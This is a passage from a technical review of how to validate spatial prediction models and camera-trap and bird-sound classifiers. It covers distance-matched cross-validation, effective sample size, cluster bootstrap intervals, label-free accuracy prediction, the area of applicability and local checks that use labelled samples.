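In *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*, Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022) proposed a compromise in which the distances from test points to training points match the distances from the places where the model will be used. For example, if half of the places on a map are more than 20 km from the nearest training point, about half of the test points should be too.

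The original method leaves out one point at a time, which is slow for large datasets. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, developed a version with *k* folds, which works as follows:

1. The program measures the distance from each place on the map to the nearest training point.
2. It measures the distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour. If the training points aren't significantly more crowded than the places on the map require, it uses random folds and stops.
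3. Otherwise it groups the training points into clusters, trying up to 100 different numbers of clusters, and merges the clusters into *k* folds each time.
4. For each attempt, it measures the distance from every test point to the nearest training point outside its fold.
5. It keeps the folds whose distances are most like those in the first step.

The program judges the match by

$$W = \int \left| G_{\text{test}}(r) - G_{\text{map}}(r) \right| \, dr,$$

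where *G*(*r*) is the share of points with a training point within distance *r*. *W* is the area between the two curves, and it is zero for a perfect match.

Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the method on an artificial species in Spain and Portugal, with 100 training points in five different arrangements. The matched folds gave reasonably good estimates for all five. Random folds failed when the points were clustered, and spatial folds usually overestimated the error. Estimates were also better when *W* was lower, so researchers can use *W* to get some idea of how far to trust the result. With 4,000 strongly clustered points, the new version took 1.2 minutes instead of 4.8 days.

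Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, tested matched folds on the opponents' Amazon simulation. They added two situations, one where the training data missed part of the map and one where the map covered an entirely new region. They argue that most real projects fall between a well-covered map and a new region, so neither random nor spatial folds can be right for all of them. Matched folds gave reliable estimates in every situation except the new region, where they still underestimated the error. If a region is unlike all of the training data, no way of dividing those data can imitate it. They therefore advise reporting an accuracy only for places similar enough to the training data. They also accept the main point of the 2021 objection, that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate.

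A test can differ from the planned use in ways other than distance. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) studied a model of nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, using data from 503 German monitoring stations. Half of the stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution varies more in cities and is harder to predict there, so an ordinary test overstates the error for the country as a whole.

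Their remedy is to weight the test results:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_i w_i L_i,$$

where *L<sub>i</sub>* is the error on test point *i* and the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* add up to one. A program chooses the weights so that the test points, taken together, have the same mix of distances and environmental conditions as the whole map. In an invented example, the average error is 6 units at city stations and 3 at rural ones. Half of the stations are in cities, so the plain average is 4.5. If cities cover 2% of the map, the weighted average is 0.02 × 6 + 0.98 × 3, or 3.06.

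In the real data, weighting typically lowered the estimated error by 15–35%. Nobody knows the true error across Germany, so the main evidence that the lower estimate is more accurate comes from simulations. In the simulations, distance matching removed the bias when the training points were clustered, but not when they came mostly from one kind of environment. Weighting by both distance and environment nearly removed it in both cases. Brenning and Suesse designed these simulations themselves, but they found similar results in a second experiment they adapted from Milà and colleagues.

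Weighting makes the estimate less certain. The few rural stations had to represent most of the country, so they received large weights, and the 503 stations provided only as much information as 63 equally weighted ones. Weighting also can't correct for conditions that no test point covers.

The software package *blockCV* now offers most of these designs. Its July 2026 manual lists spatial blocks, existing groups (such as sites), buffers and distance matching, along with a tool that compares the test distances with those on the map.

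None of these matching and weighting studies tested image classifiers, and the Borneo results suggest that matching on distance in kilometres would work poorly for camera traps. A developer would have to match on something closer to the cause of the errors, such as how similar the backgrounds are or how many images were taken at night. This may be difficult, because when Brenning and Suesse matched folds on environmental variables instead of distance, the estimates were biased in every simulation where the training points weren't random.

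### Many images from few cameras

Suitable test cameras make a score relevant to the planned use, and the score's precision depends mainly on how many cameras there are. If a classifier mistakes bobcats for coyotes at one camera, testing it on a thousand more images from that camera will mostly produce the same mistake.

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent images that would give the same precision:

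$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\,r}$$

Here *n* is the total number of test images, *m* is the number of images per camera, and *r* is the correlation between the results (right or wrong) for two images from the same camera. If *r* is 0, the effective sample size is *n*. If *r* is 1, all images from a camera have the same result, and the effective sample size is the number of cameras.

With 10,000 images from 20 cameras, *m* is 500. If *r* is 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9, and the effective sample size is about 196. The table shows other combinations with the same correlation.

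| Cameras | Images per camera | Total images | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 196 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 200 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 1,695 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 7,143 |

Taking ten times as many images with the same 20 cameras adds almost nothing to the effective sample size, which cannot exceed the number of cameras divided by *r*, or 200 in this example. Spreading the original 10,000 images over 200 cameras makes the effective sample size nearly nine times as large.

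If a classifier is 80% accurate on 10,000 independent images, the 95% margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way. With an effective sample size of 196, the margin is 5.6 points, so a three-point difference between two classifiers tested on separate test sets of this effective size could easily be chance.

Even a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to large differences between cameras. For a classifier with an average accuracy of 80%, accuracy at single cameras would have a standard deviation of about 13 points. The Canadian results suggest that this is realistic. Each of the five test groups had about seven cameras, and the groups' scores had a standard deviation of 5.7 points. If the cameras counted equally and varied independently, the standard deviation for single cameras would be about 5.7 × √7, or 15 points. That gives an *r* of roughly 0.1, though five scores are too few for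 a precise estimate.

The formula assumes the same number of images from each camera. Real collections are uneven, and if a few cameras supply most of the images, the effective sample size is even smaller.

### Resampling whole clusters

Researchers don't have to know *r* to calculate an honest margin of error. They can use a cluster bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new test sets from the existing one. Fergus did this for DeepFaune-SSA and the three models he compared with it. The procedure was:

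1. A program sorted the test images into 5,632 clusters, which were camera sites in the Kenyan and Malawian data.
2. It drew clusters at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appeared several times and others not at all.
3. It calculated the accuracy on all the images in the drawn clusters.
4. It repeated the second and third steps 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

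If a model does badly at a few sites with many images, its accuracy depends heavily on how often the program draws those sites, so the interval is wide. Resampling single images would hide this, because every draw would contain nearly the same share of images from each site.

DeepFaune-SSA's accuracy of 0.901 had an interval from 0.894 to 0.908, or 0.7 percentage points either way. Treating the 27,678 images as independent would have given about 0.35 points either way, so the images provided about as much information as 7,000 independent ones. SpeciesNet's interval on the same images ran from 0.503 to 0.557, which corresponds to only about 1,300 independent images. Its errors were evidently more concentrated at particular sites, probably because it often failed to name certain species, such as roan antelope and aardvark, that are common at some sites and absent from others. The correlation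 *r* therefore depends on the classifier as well as on the cameras.

The bootstrap intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. The Namibian data had no site numbers, so *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* treats each image sequence there as a separate cluster. The bootstrap therefore counts two sequences from one camera as independent, even though they share a background and often a species. DeepFaune-SSA's interval for Namibia is about half as wide as the one for Malawi, although the two countries supplied similar numbers of images and the accuracies were close. The different clustering may explain much of the difference in width.

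The intervals also account only for uncertainty from the choice of sites within these three projects. SpeciesNet's accuracy in Malawi was 0.342, far below its overall interval of 0.503 to 0.557. A ranger in a fourth country could get a result just as far from the average. Accounting for differences between projects would require resampling whole projects in the bootstrap, and three are too few.

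## Predicting accuracy at a new site without labels

A test on held-out cameras estimates a classifier's average accuracy at new sites, but accuracy varies a lot from one site to the next. A team that has just put up a camera wants to know the accuracy at that camera, but at first it has thousands of pictures and no labels. Researchers have tried to predict accuracy from a classifier's score at familiar sites, its agreement with other classifiers, its confidence, and how closely the new data resemble the training data. Some of these methods help users choose between classifiers or notice a problem, but none has reliably predicted accuracy at a single camera.

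No method can predict accuracy at every new site from unlabeled pictures, because pictures alone don't determine their labels. Suppose two species look identical in blurred night pictures, and each lives in a different valley. A classifier that labels every picture as the first species is right in one valley and wrong in the other, even though the two sets of pictures may be indistinguishable. Predicting accuracy without labels therefore requires an assumption about how new sites differ from familiar ones.

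### The line between familiar-site and new-site scores

The experiments in *Accuracy on the Line* involved about 3,000 trained models. For each dataset, the team trained models of many designs on the same data, tested each one on familiar data and on shifted data, and plotted one score against the other. On many datasets the points lay close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}) \approx a \times \Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{familiar}}) + b$$

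Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The conversion spreads out scores near 100%, where a rise from 98% to 99% halves the error rate.

On satellite images, the line explained 98.4% of the variation between models (R² = 0.984). Training for longer, or on more data of the same kind, generally moved a model along the line but not off it.

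The relation was looser for iWildCam, the camera-trap benchmark, where the team used macro F1 instead of accuracy. R² was 0.881 for 66 networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and 0.536 for 63 networks trained only on camera-trap pictures. Some of the scatter is probably noise, because many of the 182 categories have ten or fewer test pictures. But the two groups also followed different lines, and weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small, shifted the pretrained group's line. Two networks with the same score at familiar sites can therefore be expected to score differently at new sites if their training differed.

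Baek, Jiang and colleagues fitted a single line to the iWildCam results of at least 150 networks from the same collection in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022). The line had slope *a* = 0.70, intercept *b* = −0.037 and R² = 0.738. For a classifier that is 75% accurate at familiar sites, Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.674. The line gives 0.70 × 0.674 − 0.037 = 0.435, which converts back to an accuracy of about 67% at new sites. A classifier that is 85% accurate at familiar sites would get about 75%.

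This calculation still needs labels, because someone had to label pictures from the new cameras to fit the line. The line also describes the 48 new cameras as a group. The uneven results of the American species model MLWIC2 suggest that each outside collection would need its own line. The result is more useful for choosing between classifiers, because if the line holds, the one that does best at familiar sites will probably also do best at new ones.

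*Accuracy on the Line* offers a simple mathematical model of why such lines occur. Pictures of two categories form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. A new site multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and pushes them in a random direction. With enough dimensions, the random push hardly affects any given classifier, so all of them fall near a line with slope α/γ.

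The result depends on the shift being unrelated to the classifier. If the shift is concentrated in the features the classifier relies on, accuracy can fall far below the line. A new camera may cause such a shift for a classifier that relies on backgrounds, which is one reason to be cautious about the line in this field. Pretraining on varied pictures can give a classifier some information about the shift and raise its accuracy above the line.

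The familiar-site test also has to be strictly separated from the training data. An early version of iWildCam put pictures from the same burst in both the training set and the familiar-site test. This made the relation between familiar-site and new-site scores much weaker: the pretrained networks all scored high at familiar sites, but their scores at new cameras varied widely. Some training settings differed too, but the team is confident that the split was the main cause. A leak between training and test data therefore also makes it harder to tell which classifier is best.

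### Where the relation weakens or reverses

The clearest exception in *Accuracy on the Line* is a dataset of tissue images for detecting tumours, where the new site is a hospital that supplied no training images. Among models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread.

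One possible reason is that the test patches came from few slides, which made many of them near-copies of each other. The team simulated this with everyday photographs by building a large test set from altered copies of a few originals. R² fell from 0.94 with many originals to 0.66 with very few. A camera-trap test with thousands of pictures from a handful of cameras has the same weakness.

The relation can also turn negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels and nuisance features, which are parts of the input that carry no information about the label, can together cause this. Suppose some empty frames in a training set have the label "deer". To fit them, a network has to use incidental details, such as the position of a branch. A network that memorises more of these details could gain a little accuracy at the familiar cameras and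 lose much more at new ones. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the new-site error of a simple linear classifier under such conditions. Camera-trap collections often have both wrong labels and nuisance features, but the relation stayed positive on iWildCam, so the combination doesn't always reverse it.

The moth classifiers already show a mild reversal, since a larger input size raised their accuracy on photographs but lowered it on trap images.

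### From ImageNet to camera traps

A project choosing a pretrained network may have no camera-trap score, only the network's published accuracy on ImageNet. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested how well that figure predicts accuracy on six practical datasets, including the Caltech camera-trap collection. They took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, trained each one further on every dataset, and tuned the training settings separately for each network.

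Across all 19 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more accurate on the camera-trap pictures. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, which include any that a project would now consider, the correlation was only 0.17. The slope was 0.11, so a network 10 points better on ImageNet was on average about 1 point better on the camera-trap pictures. That was still the second-steepest slope among the six datasets, and for four of them, including leaf diseases and satellite images, the slope was 0.05 or less.

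Fang and colleagues used only the Caltech test pictures from familiar sites, so their result doesn't show whether a better ImageNet network loses less accuracy at a new camera. It also doesn't contradict the linear trends in *Accuracy on the Line*, where every model learned the same task from the same data and was then tested on new data without further training. Fang and colleagues trained each network on a new task between the two scores, and that training may have evened out differences between the networks.

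Small differences in ImageNet score are worth little effort. On several of the other datasets, changes suited to the task, such as varying the colours of training images or adding more data, helped more than a newer network. Much larger pretrained models may still be worth trying. Fang and colleagues reached 83.4% on the Caltech pictures with a big CLIP model and extra image variations, and the large biology model BioCLIP 2 did far better than a small network on images from moth traps.

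### Agreement between classifiers

Two classifiers agree on a picture if they give it the same label, whether or not the label is right. Measuring agreement takes no human labels, so a project can do it on pictures from a new camera. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracies at familiar and new sites lie on a line, the agreements between pairs of neural networks usually lie on nearly the same line. Their simplest method uses this to estimate *a* and *b* without labels from the new site:

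1. The user collects several networks trained on the same data. Versions saved at different stages of one training run can serve.
2. On labelled pictures from familiar sites, a program measures the accuracy of each network and the agreement of each pair.
3. On unlabelled pictures from the new site, it measures the agreement of each pair again.
4. It converts the agreements with the probit function and fits a line through them, with one point for each pair.
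5. It puts each network's familiar-site accuracy into the equation of that line to predict its accuracy at the new site.

A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others at the new site. Baek and colleagues compared it with four older methods. Average confidence uses a network's mean confidence on the new pictures as its predicted accuracy. Thresholded confidence sets a cutoff so that the share of familiar pictures with confidence above it equals the network's accuracy on those pictures. The predicted accuracy is then the share of new pictures above the same cutoff. DOC-Feat is also based on confidence. Plain agreement takes the rate at which two networks agree as the predicted accuracy. The table gives each method's average absolute error in percentage points.

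| Method | Satellite images | Tumour images | Camera traps (iWildCam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALine-D | 1.30 | 5.47 | 4.95 |
| Thresholded confidence | 1.53 | 11.93 | 12.12 |
| Average confidence | 2.89 | 13.30 | 4.46 |
| DOC-Feat | 2.60 | 13.57 | 5.02 |
| Plain agreement | 8.99 | 6.79 | 7.35 |

ALine-D's estimates were within about two percentage points of the real accuracy on most of the datasets where the agreements formed a clear line. On iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset, the agreements didn't form a clear line (R² was 0.424), and the slope was 0.41, compared with 0.70 for the line fitted to real accuracies. For a classifier with 75% accuracy at familiar sites, the agreement line would predict 57% at new ones, while the line fitted to real accuracies gives 67%. ALine-D's error on iWildCam was smaller than this on average, but simply using the classifier's average confidence was slightly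 more accurate still. The comparison favours average confidence a little, because Baek and colleagues tested that method with and without an adjustment of the probabilities and reported the better result.

The method's main advantage is that a user can see a poor fit, such as an R² of 0.424, without labels and before trusting the prediction. An average confidence of 80% looks the same whether or not it matches the true accuracy. But networks trained on the same pictures can share a mistake. If they all associate dry gullies with coyotes, they will agree on the wrong label for every empty gully at the new site.

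An average error of five points could be good enough for planning, but it applies to predictions for 48 cameras pooled together. In 2026, Jeon and colleagues tested whether average confidence tracks accuracy at single cameras, using BioCLIP 2 without local training at each of their 546 sites. They gave the model the list of species expected at each camera and compared its average confidence on the camera's pictures with its accuracy there. Accuracy varied widely between cameras. Its correlation with confidence was moderate, and many cameras didn't fit the pattern. Jeon and colleagues concluded that confidence alone can't reliably identify the cameras where the model is good enough to use as it is, and they describe the problem as open.

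They also tried to use unlabelled pictures to predict whether retraining a model on a camera's latest pictures would improve its accuracy in the next period. A rule based on confidence and another based on CLIP image features both did about as well as random guessing.

### The area of applicability

Map-makers usually ask a more modest question, which is whether a place resembles the training data closely enough for the tested error to hold there. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to answer it for models like the biomass map of Central Africa. They define the area of applicability as the area where a model's cross-validation error applies on average. To find it, a user needs the model's inputs at every place on the map (the predictors, such as temperature and rainfall) but no labels there. The method has six steps:

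1. A program scales each predictor by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Degrees and millimetres then become comparable.
2. It multiplies each scaled predictor by the predictor's importance in the model. One measure of importance is how much the error grows when someone shuffles that predictor's values.
3. For each new place, it finds the nearest training point. "Nearest" refers to the weighted predictors, not to kilometres.
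4. It divides the distance to that point by the average distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
5. It calculates the index for every training point as well, using the nearest training point in a different cross-validation fold, and sets a cut-off near the top of these values.
6. It marks every place whose index is above the cut-off as outside the area.

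In symbols, the index of a new place *k* is

$$DI_k = \frac{\min_i d(k, i)}{\bar{d}}, \qquad d(k, i) = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 \, (x_{kj} - x_{ij})^2},$$

where *x* stands for the scaled predictors, *w<sub>j</sub>* is the importance of predictor *j*, *i* runs over the training points, and *d̄* is the average distance between training points. An index of 0 means that the place has exactly the same predictors as some training point. An index above 1 means that it is further from its nearest training point than two training points are from each other on average.

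An invented biomass model predicts from temperature, which has an importance of 2, and yearly rainfall, which has an importance of 1. In the training data, temperature averages 10 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and rainfall averages 800 mm with a standard deviation of 200 mm. The average distance between training points is 2.8, and the same training plot is nearest to both new places.

| | Temperature | Scaled and weighted | Rainfall | Scaled and weighted |
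|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training plot | 14 °C | 2.0 | 1,200 mm | 2.0 |
| Place A | 18 °C | 4.0 | 1,000 mm | 1.0 |
| Place B | 13 °C | 1.5 | 1,100 mm | 1.5 |

Place A differs from the plot by 2.0 on one predictor and 1.0 on the other, so its distance is √(2.0² + 1.0²) = 2.24 and its index is 2.24 ÷ 2.8 = 0.80. Place B is 0.71 from the plot, so its index is 0.71 ÷ 2.8 = 0.25.

Meyer and Pebesma's first version set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the training points' values. The version they published in 2021 uses the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles, according to *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for checking map models. If the quartiles of the training values are 0.10 and 0.26, the cut-off is 0.26 + 1.5 × 0.16, or 0.50. This puts Place B inside the area and Place A outside it.

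The first version did well in simulations. Meyer and Pebesma invented 81 quantities that depended on the climate of Europe, sampled each at 25 to 100 random points, and trained a random forest on every sample, 972 in all. They knew the true values everywhere, so they could measure the true error. Inside the area, it closely matched the cross-validation error on average; outside, it was much larger. In one example with 50 training points, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the typical true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. The index was also a better guide to the errors than disagreement among the random forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty.

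The area where an error estimate applies depends on how the user tests the model. In a second example, the 500 training points were in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, the cross-validation error was 0.021, and the area it applied to was small because nearly every training point had a close neighbour in another fold. When each cluster was kept within a single fold, the error rose to 0.039 but applied to a considerably larger area. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.024 and 0.043, so each estimate was about right for its own area. Testing with random folds is misleading mainly when a user applies the resulting error to the whole map.

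### What the distance cannot detect

The method can't account for a variable that nobody measured. If loggers cut down half the trees at Place B last year, its temperature and rainfall are unchanged, so its index is still 0.25, but the model now predicts about twice the true biomass. The method also can't detect a change in the relation between predictors and labels. For example, trees in another region may have denser wood, so the same climate goes with more biomass.

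These problems hardly arose in the simulations, where the predictors determined the true values almost completely. Meyer and Pebesma expect the index to track errors less closely when the predictors are weak. They also point out that a high index means the training data provide no evidence about such places, so a prediction there could still be right.

Using only the nearest training point also causes a problem because a single unusual plot can make a whole type of landscape seem similar to the training data. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes how the software can now also count the training points near each place.

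### Distances between neural-network features

A camera-trap classifier takes pixels as input rather than a few predictors like temperature and rainfall, and the distance between two pictures' pixels is a poor measure of whether they show similar things. The natural substitute is the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each picture before it assigns a label. Meyer and Pebesma mention an earlier proposal to measure distances between such internal features, but chose a method that also works for models without them.

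Researchers have since tried the area of applicability on embeddings of satellite images. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) maps this area for a forest model across the Carpathian Mountains, in 100-metre squares. The map marks where the model should perform as well as it did in testing. Confirming this would require labelled forest both inside and outside the area.

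Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why the distance can mislead. One number in an embedding often stands for several unrelated things. If the same number is high for deciduous forest in the training region and for irrigated fields elsewhere, the fields may lie close to the training forests in the embedding space. A forest model would then make errors on the fields, and the distance check would miss those errors.

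They tried to separate the mixed meanings with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a much longer list of mostly zeros. In their main version, the list has 1,024 numbers, about 16 of which are nonzero for each embedding. Ideally each position in the list stands for a single thing, so forests and fields would have nonzero numbers in different positions and end up far apart. They calculated the dissimilarity index on these lists in an artificial test where they knew the true answers, and concluded that the method isn't yet reliable enough for practical use.

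None of this work used camera-trap pictures. The closest evidence from insects is Leick's detector for moths of unknown species, which used the output of the DINOv2 model and did barely better than guessing on trap images. This may be partly because an ordinary classifier learns to ignore whatever didn't help it in training. If no two species in the training set differed in ear shape, the classifier's features may not record it, and a new species with different ears could have nearly the same features as a familiar one.

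### Declining to answer and giving broader labels

A user who can't predict a classifier's overall accuracy can still filter out its least certain answers. The simplest way is to set a confidence threshold and send every picture below it to a person. A program can also add up the probabilities of related species and answer with a broader group. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a probability of 40% for buffalo, 30% for eland and 15% for roan antelope. No species reaches a threshold of 65%, but all three belong to the family Bovidae and their probabilities add up to 85%, so the program answers "bovidae family".

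This leaves fewer usable records. The African comparison in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* allows a rough calculation for 1,000 pictures. The calculation uses SpeciesNet, which falls back on broader labels, and DeepFaune-SSA, which names a species whenever it finds an animal.

| Result per 1,000 pictures | SpeciesNet | DeepFaune-SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Right species | About 530 | 901 |
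| Wrong species | About 36 | About 83 |
| True but broader label | 317 | – |
| Wrong broader label | 78 | – |
| No animal label | About 40 | 16 |

When SpeciesNet named a species, it was wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 8% for DeepFaune-SSA. But it also gave about 370 fewer correct species names. The fallback rule doesn't account for the whole difference, because the two classifiers differ in many other ways. A fairer test would be to run one classifier at several thresholds and report how many pictures it gives a species name and how many of those names are right.

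When a classifier can decline to answer, readers need to know both how accurate its answers are and what share of the insects it answered for. A confidence threshold that leaves out half the insects can make a mediocre classifier look excellent. Most of the accuracies reported for the German insect classifier, for example, count only its more confident answers.

Developers usually set the confidence threshold on pictures from familiar sites, and it may not work as well elsewhere. If a network is overconfident at a new camera, many wrong answers will still pass. A sharp rise in the share of pictures below the threshold is a useful warning, even without labels, that something has changed. But a steady share doesn't show that accuracy has held up, because the network can be confident in wrong answers.

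The missing records are also spread unevenly across species. SpeciesNet gave a correct and sufficiently specific label to at most 22% of the pictures of roan antelope, aardvark, helmeted guineafowl, rhinoceros and common duiker. A project that kept only such labels would undercount these animals more than fourfold, and could mistake the undercount for a real difference in numbers.

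## Checking a model on local images and correcting its counts

Ecologists can directly measure a classifier's accuracy at a single camera by labeling a few hundred pictures from that camera. Methods that work without labels don't estimate this accuracy reliably. The labels also show how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, and ecologists can use those rates to correct its counts.

### How many pictures to label

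A local validation sample is a random set of pictures from the site of use, which people label themselves, ideally without seeing the classifier's answers. The share that the classifier got right is an estimate of its accuracy there. To estimate an accuracy *p* with a 95% margin of error of *e* either way, a project needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p\,(1-p)}{e^2}$$

pictures.

| Margin of error | Accuracy near 50% | Accuracy near 80% | Accuracy near 95% |
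|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 385 | 246 | 73 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 683 | 203 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 1,537 | 457 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 6,147 | 1,825 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. A project that doesn't know roughly how accurate its model is can plan with the 50% column, where the margins are widest. The size of the archive hardly matters, so 400 pictures out of a million give about the same margin as 400 out of 10,000.

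The pictures have to be a random draw from the whole archive. The first 400 on the memory card may cover only one week's weather and a handful of animals. With a random draw, the table applies even if many pictures are near-copies, because the estimate is only about that archive. The estimate may not apply to the camera in the next valley, or to the same camera next season.

### Rare species

A random sample contains few pictures of a rare species. If martens appear in 1% of the pictures, a sample of 400 will have about four of them. Fergus's British test had only three pictures of a red squirrel, and the classifier labelled all three as grey squirrels. Even if the pictures had been independent, missing all three would be compatible with a recall of up to about 70%.

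The usual remedy is a stratified sample, which takes a set number of pictures from each of several groups. The groups are normally the classifier's labels, because nobody knows the true species in advance. Suppose a classifier has labelled 200 of 10,000 pictures "marten". People check 100 of these and find 80 martens, which gives a precision of 80% and about 160 correctly labelled martens. They also check 300 of the other 9,800 pictures and find one marten. That scales up to about 33 missed martens, which gives a recall of 160 ÷ 193, or 83%.

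The precision is fairly well measured, but the recall is not. Finding one marten in 300 pictures could mean that the model missed anywhere from one to about 180 martens, so the recall could be anywhere from 47% to 99%. Checking more pictures where a miss is likely, such as those with "marten" as the second guess, would narrow this range. Each group of pictures must then count in proportion to its size in the archive.

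Studies of bird sounds often sample this way. *Evaluation of an autonomous acoustic surveying technique for grassland bird communities* checked 60 random detections for each of 20 species in Nebraska, and measured recall separately on 50 random two-minute recordings. With 60 detections, a precision of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so a sample this size is large enough to spot an unusable species label but too small to compare two labels with similar precision.

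### Three platforms on users' own pictures

Vélez, McShea and colleagues (2022), in *An evaluation of platforms for processing camera-trap data using artificial intelligence*, compared expert labels with the output of ready-made software on four image collections that had not been used to train it. The images came from Montana, Colombia, the Kgalagadi in southern Africa and the Annamite mountains in South-East Asia. Three platforms identified species: Wildlife Insights, Conservation AI and MLWIC2, the American package whose results on outside collections had been uneven.

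Recall for single species was below 0.70 on nearly all the collections. Precision was sometimes above 0.90, so a species label could be trustworthy even though the software missed many animals. Scores were usually higher for broader groups such as families. A few distinctive species were easy to identify; for example, Wildlife Insights reached an F1 of 0.99 for ostriches.

The team also tested how well MegaDetector and MLWIC2 separated pictures with animals from empty ones at a confidence threshold of 0.65. This test excluded the Montana collection because it had no empty pictures.

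| Collection | MegaDetector precision | MegaDetector recall | MLWIC2 precision | MLWIC2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kgalagadi | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Colombia | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Annamites | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

MLWIC2 had an F1 of 0.89 on pictures from Colombia, the same as a program that answered "animal" every time would have had. About 80% of the pictures contained an animal, according to *Chapter 2 Camera-trap data*, part of an online guide to these tests, so that program would have had a precision of about 0.80 and a recall of 1. A local check is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer is at the site.

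Vélez and colleagues advise most users to have a person review the software's labels. The software can group pictures by label and confidence, so a reviewer can confirm or correct a whole group at once. They also recommend trying a range of confidence thresholds on one's own data, because a lower threshold finds more animals but also produces more false alarms. A project that wants no human review will probably have to train a model on pictures from its own area. The software dates from 2022 and newer classifiers are better, but results in 2026 are still uneven, so the advice still applies.

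### A threshold for each site

Researchers can also use local labels to set the confidence threshold. BirdNET, a neural network that identifies birds by sound, gives each three-second clip a score between 0 and 1 for each species. The score is not the probability that the identification is correct, and that probability can differ between places even when the score is the same.

Shackleton, Passos and Macleod, in *Enhancing Avian Sound Recognition Models Detection Precision via Logistic Regression*, published in April 2026, measured this for the European robin at three British sites, with one recorder at each. They ran BirdNET with a very low threshold of 0.1 on a month of recordings. People then checked up to 300 random detections per site, and the team fitted a logistic regression, a curve that converts a score into the probability that the detection is right. The threshold is the score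 at which this probability reaches 90%:

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\ln(0.9/0.1) - \beta_0}{\beta_1},$$

where β₀ and β₁ are the intercept and slope of the fitted curve.

| Site | Threshold | Detections at 0.1, then at the new threshold | Precision before and after | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool, park | 0.54 | 299 → 109 | 66.6% → 92.7% | About 49% |
| Cairngorms, woodland | 0.23 | 113 → 34 | 82.3% → 100% | About 63% |
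| Glasgow, suburb | 0.36 | 1,240 → 346 | 72.3% → 89.3% | About 66% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. In Liverpool, for example, about 199 of the 299 original detections were correct (66.6%), as were about 101 of the 109 that remained under the new threshold (92.7%). The new thresholds removed half to two thirds of the correct detections along with most of the wrong ones. That loss may be acceptable for someone who only needs clean recordings of robin song, but it would badly distort a comparison of how much robins sing at each site.

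A score threshold chosen at one site can fail at another. The Liverpool slope was 5.73, and the threshold of 0.54 implies an intercept of about −0.90. With those values, a detection scoring 0.23 has about a 60% chance of being right in Liverpool, compared with 90% in the Cairngorms.

Precision in Glasgow was just under 90%, although most detections above the threshold should have had a better than 90% chance of being right. Song thrushes, blue tits, rain and rustling caused many of the false detections there, and some of these scored higher than real robins. Shackleton and colleagues tested each threshold on the same month of recordings they had used to set it, so precision in another month could be lower.

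Thresholds differ between species too. In *Living Together, Singing Together*, the score that gave a 90% chance of a correct label was 0.603 for one tropical wren species and 0.428 for another. Setting a separate threshold for every species and site requires a lot of checking. *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* argues that a single high threshold, with a check of the uncommon species, is good enough for recording which birds are present. Its evidence comes from one site in a southern German city.

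### Training on the past and testing on the next period

If a local check shows poor accuracy, the obvious next step is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the labelled pictures. Jeon and colleagues tested how well this works when a camera stays in place while the seasons and animals change. Their benchmark, StreamTrap, covers 546 cameras from 17 public collections, each with more than 1,000 pictures over at least six months.

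They began by having BioCLIP 2 choose from the list of species expected at each camera. They scored it by averaging its accuracy across species, so that rare and common species count equally. Without local training, BioCLIP 2 scored above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162. It depended heavily on the local species list. At ten randomly chosen cameras, its average score fell from 82.5% to 37.8% when it had to choose among all 1,096 categories in the benchmark.

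For fine-tuning, the team imitated the order in which a project receives its pictures:

1. A program divides each camera's pictures into periods of 30 days, and merges any period with fewer than 200 pictures into a neighbouring one.
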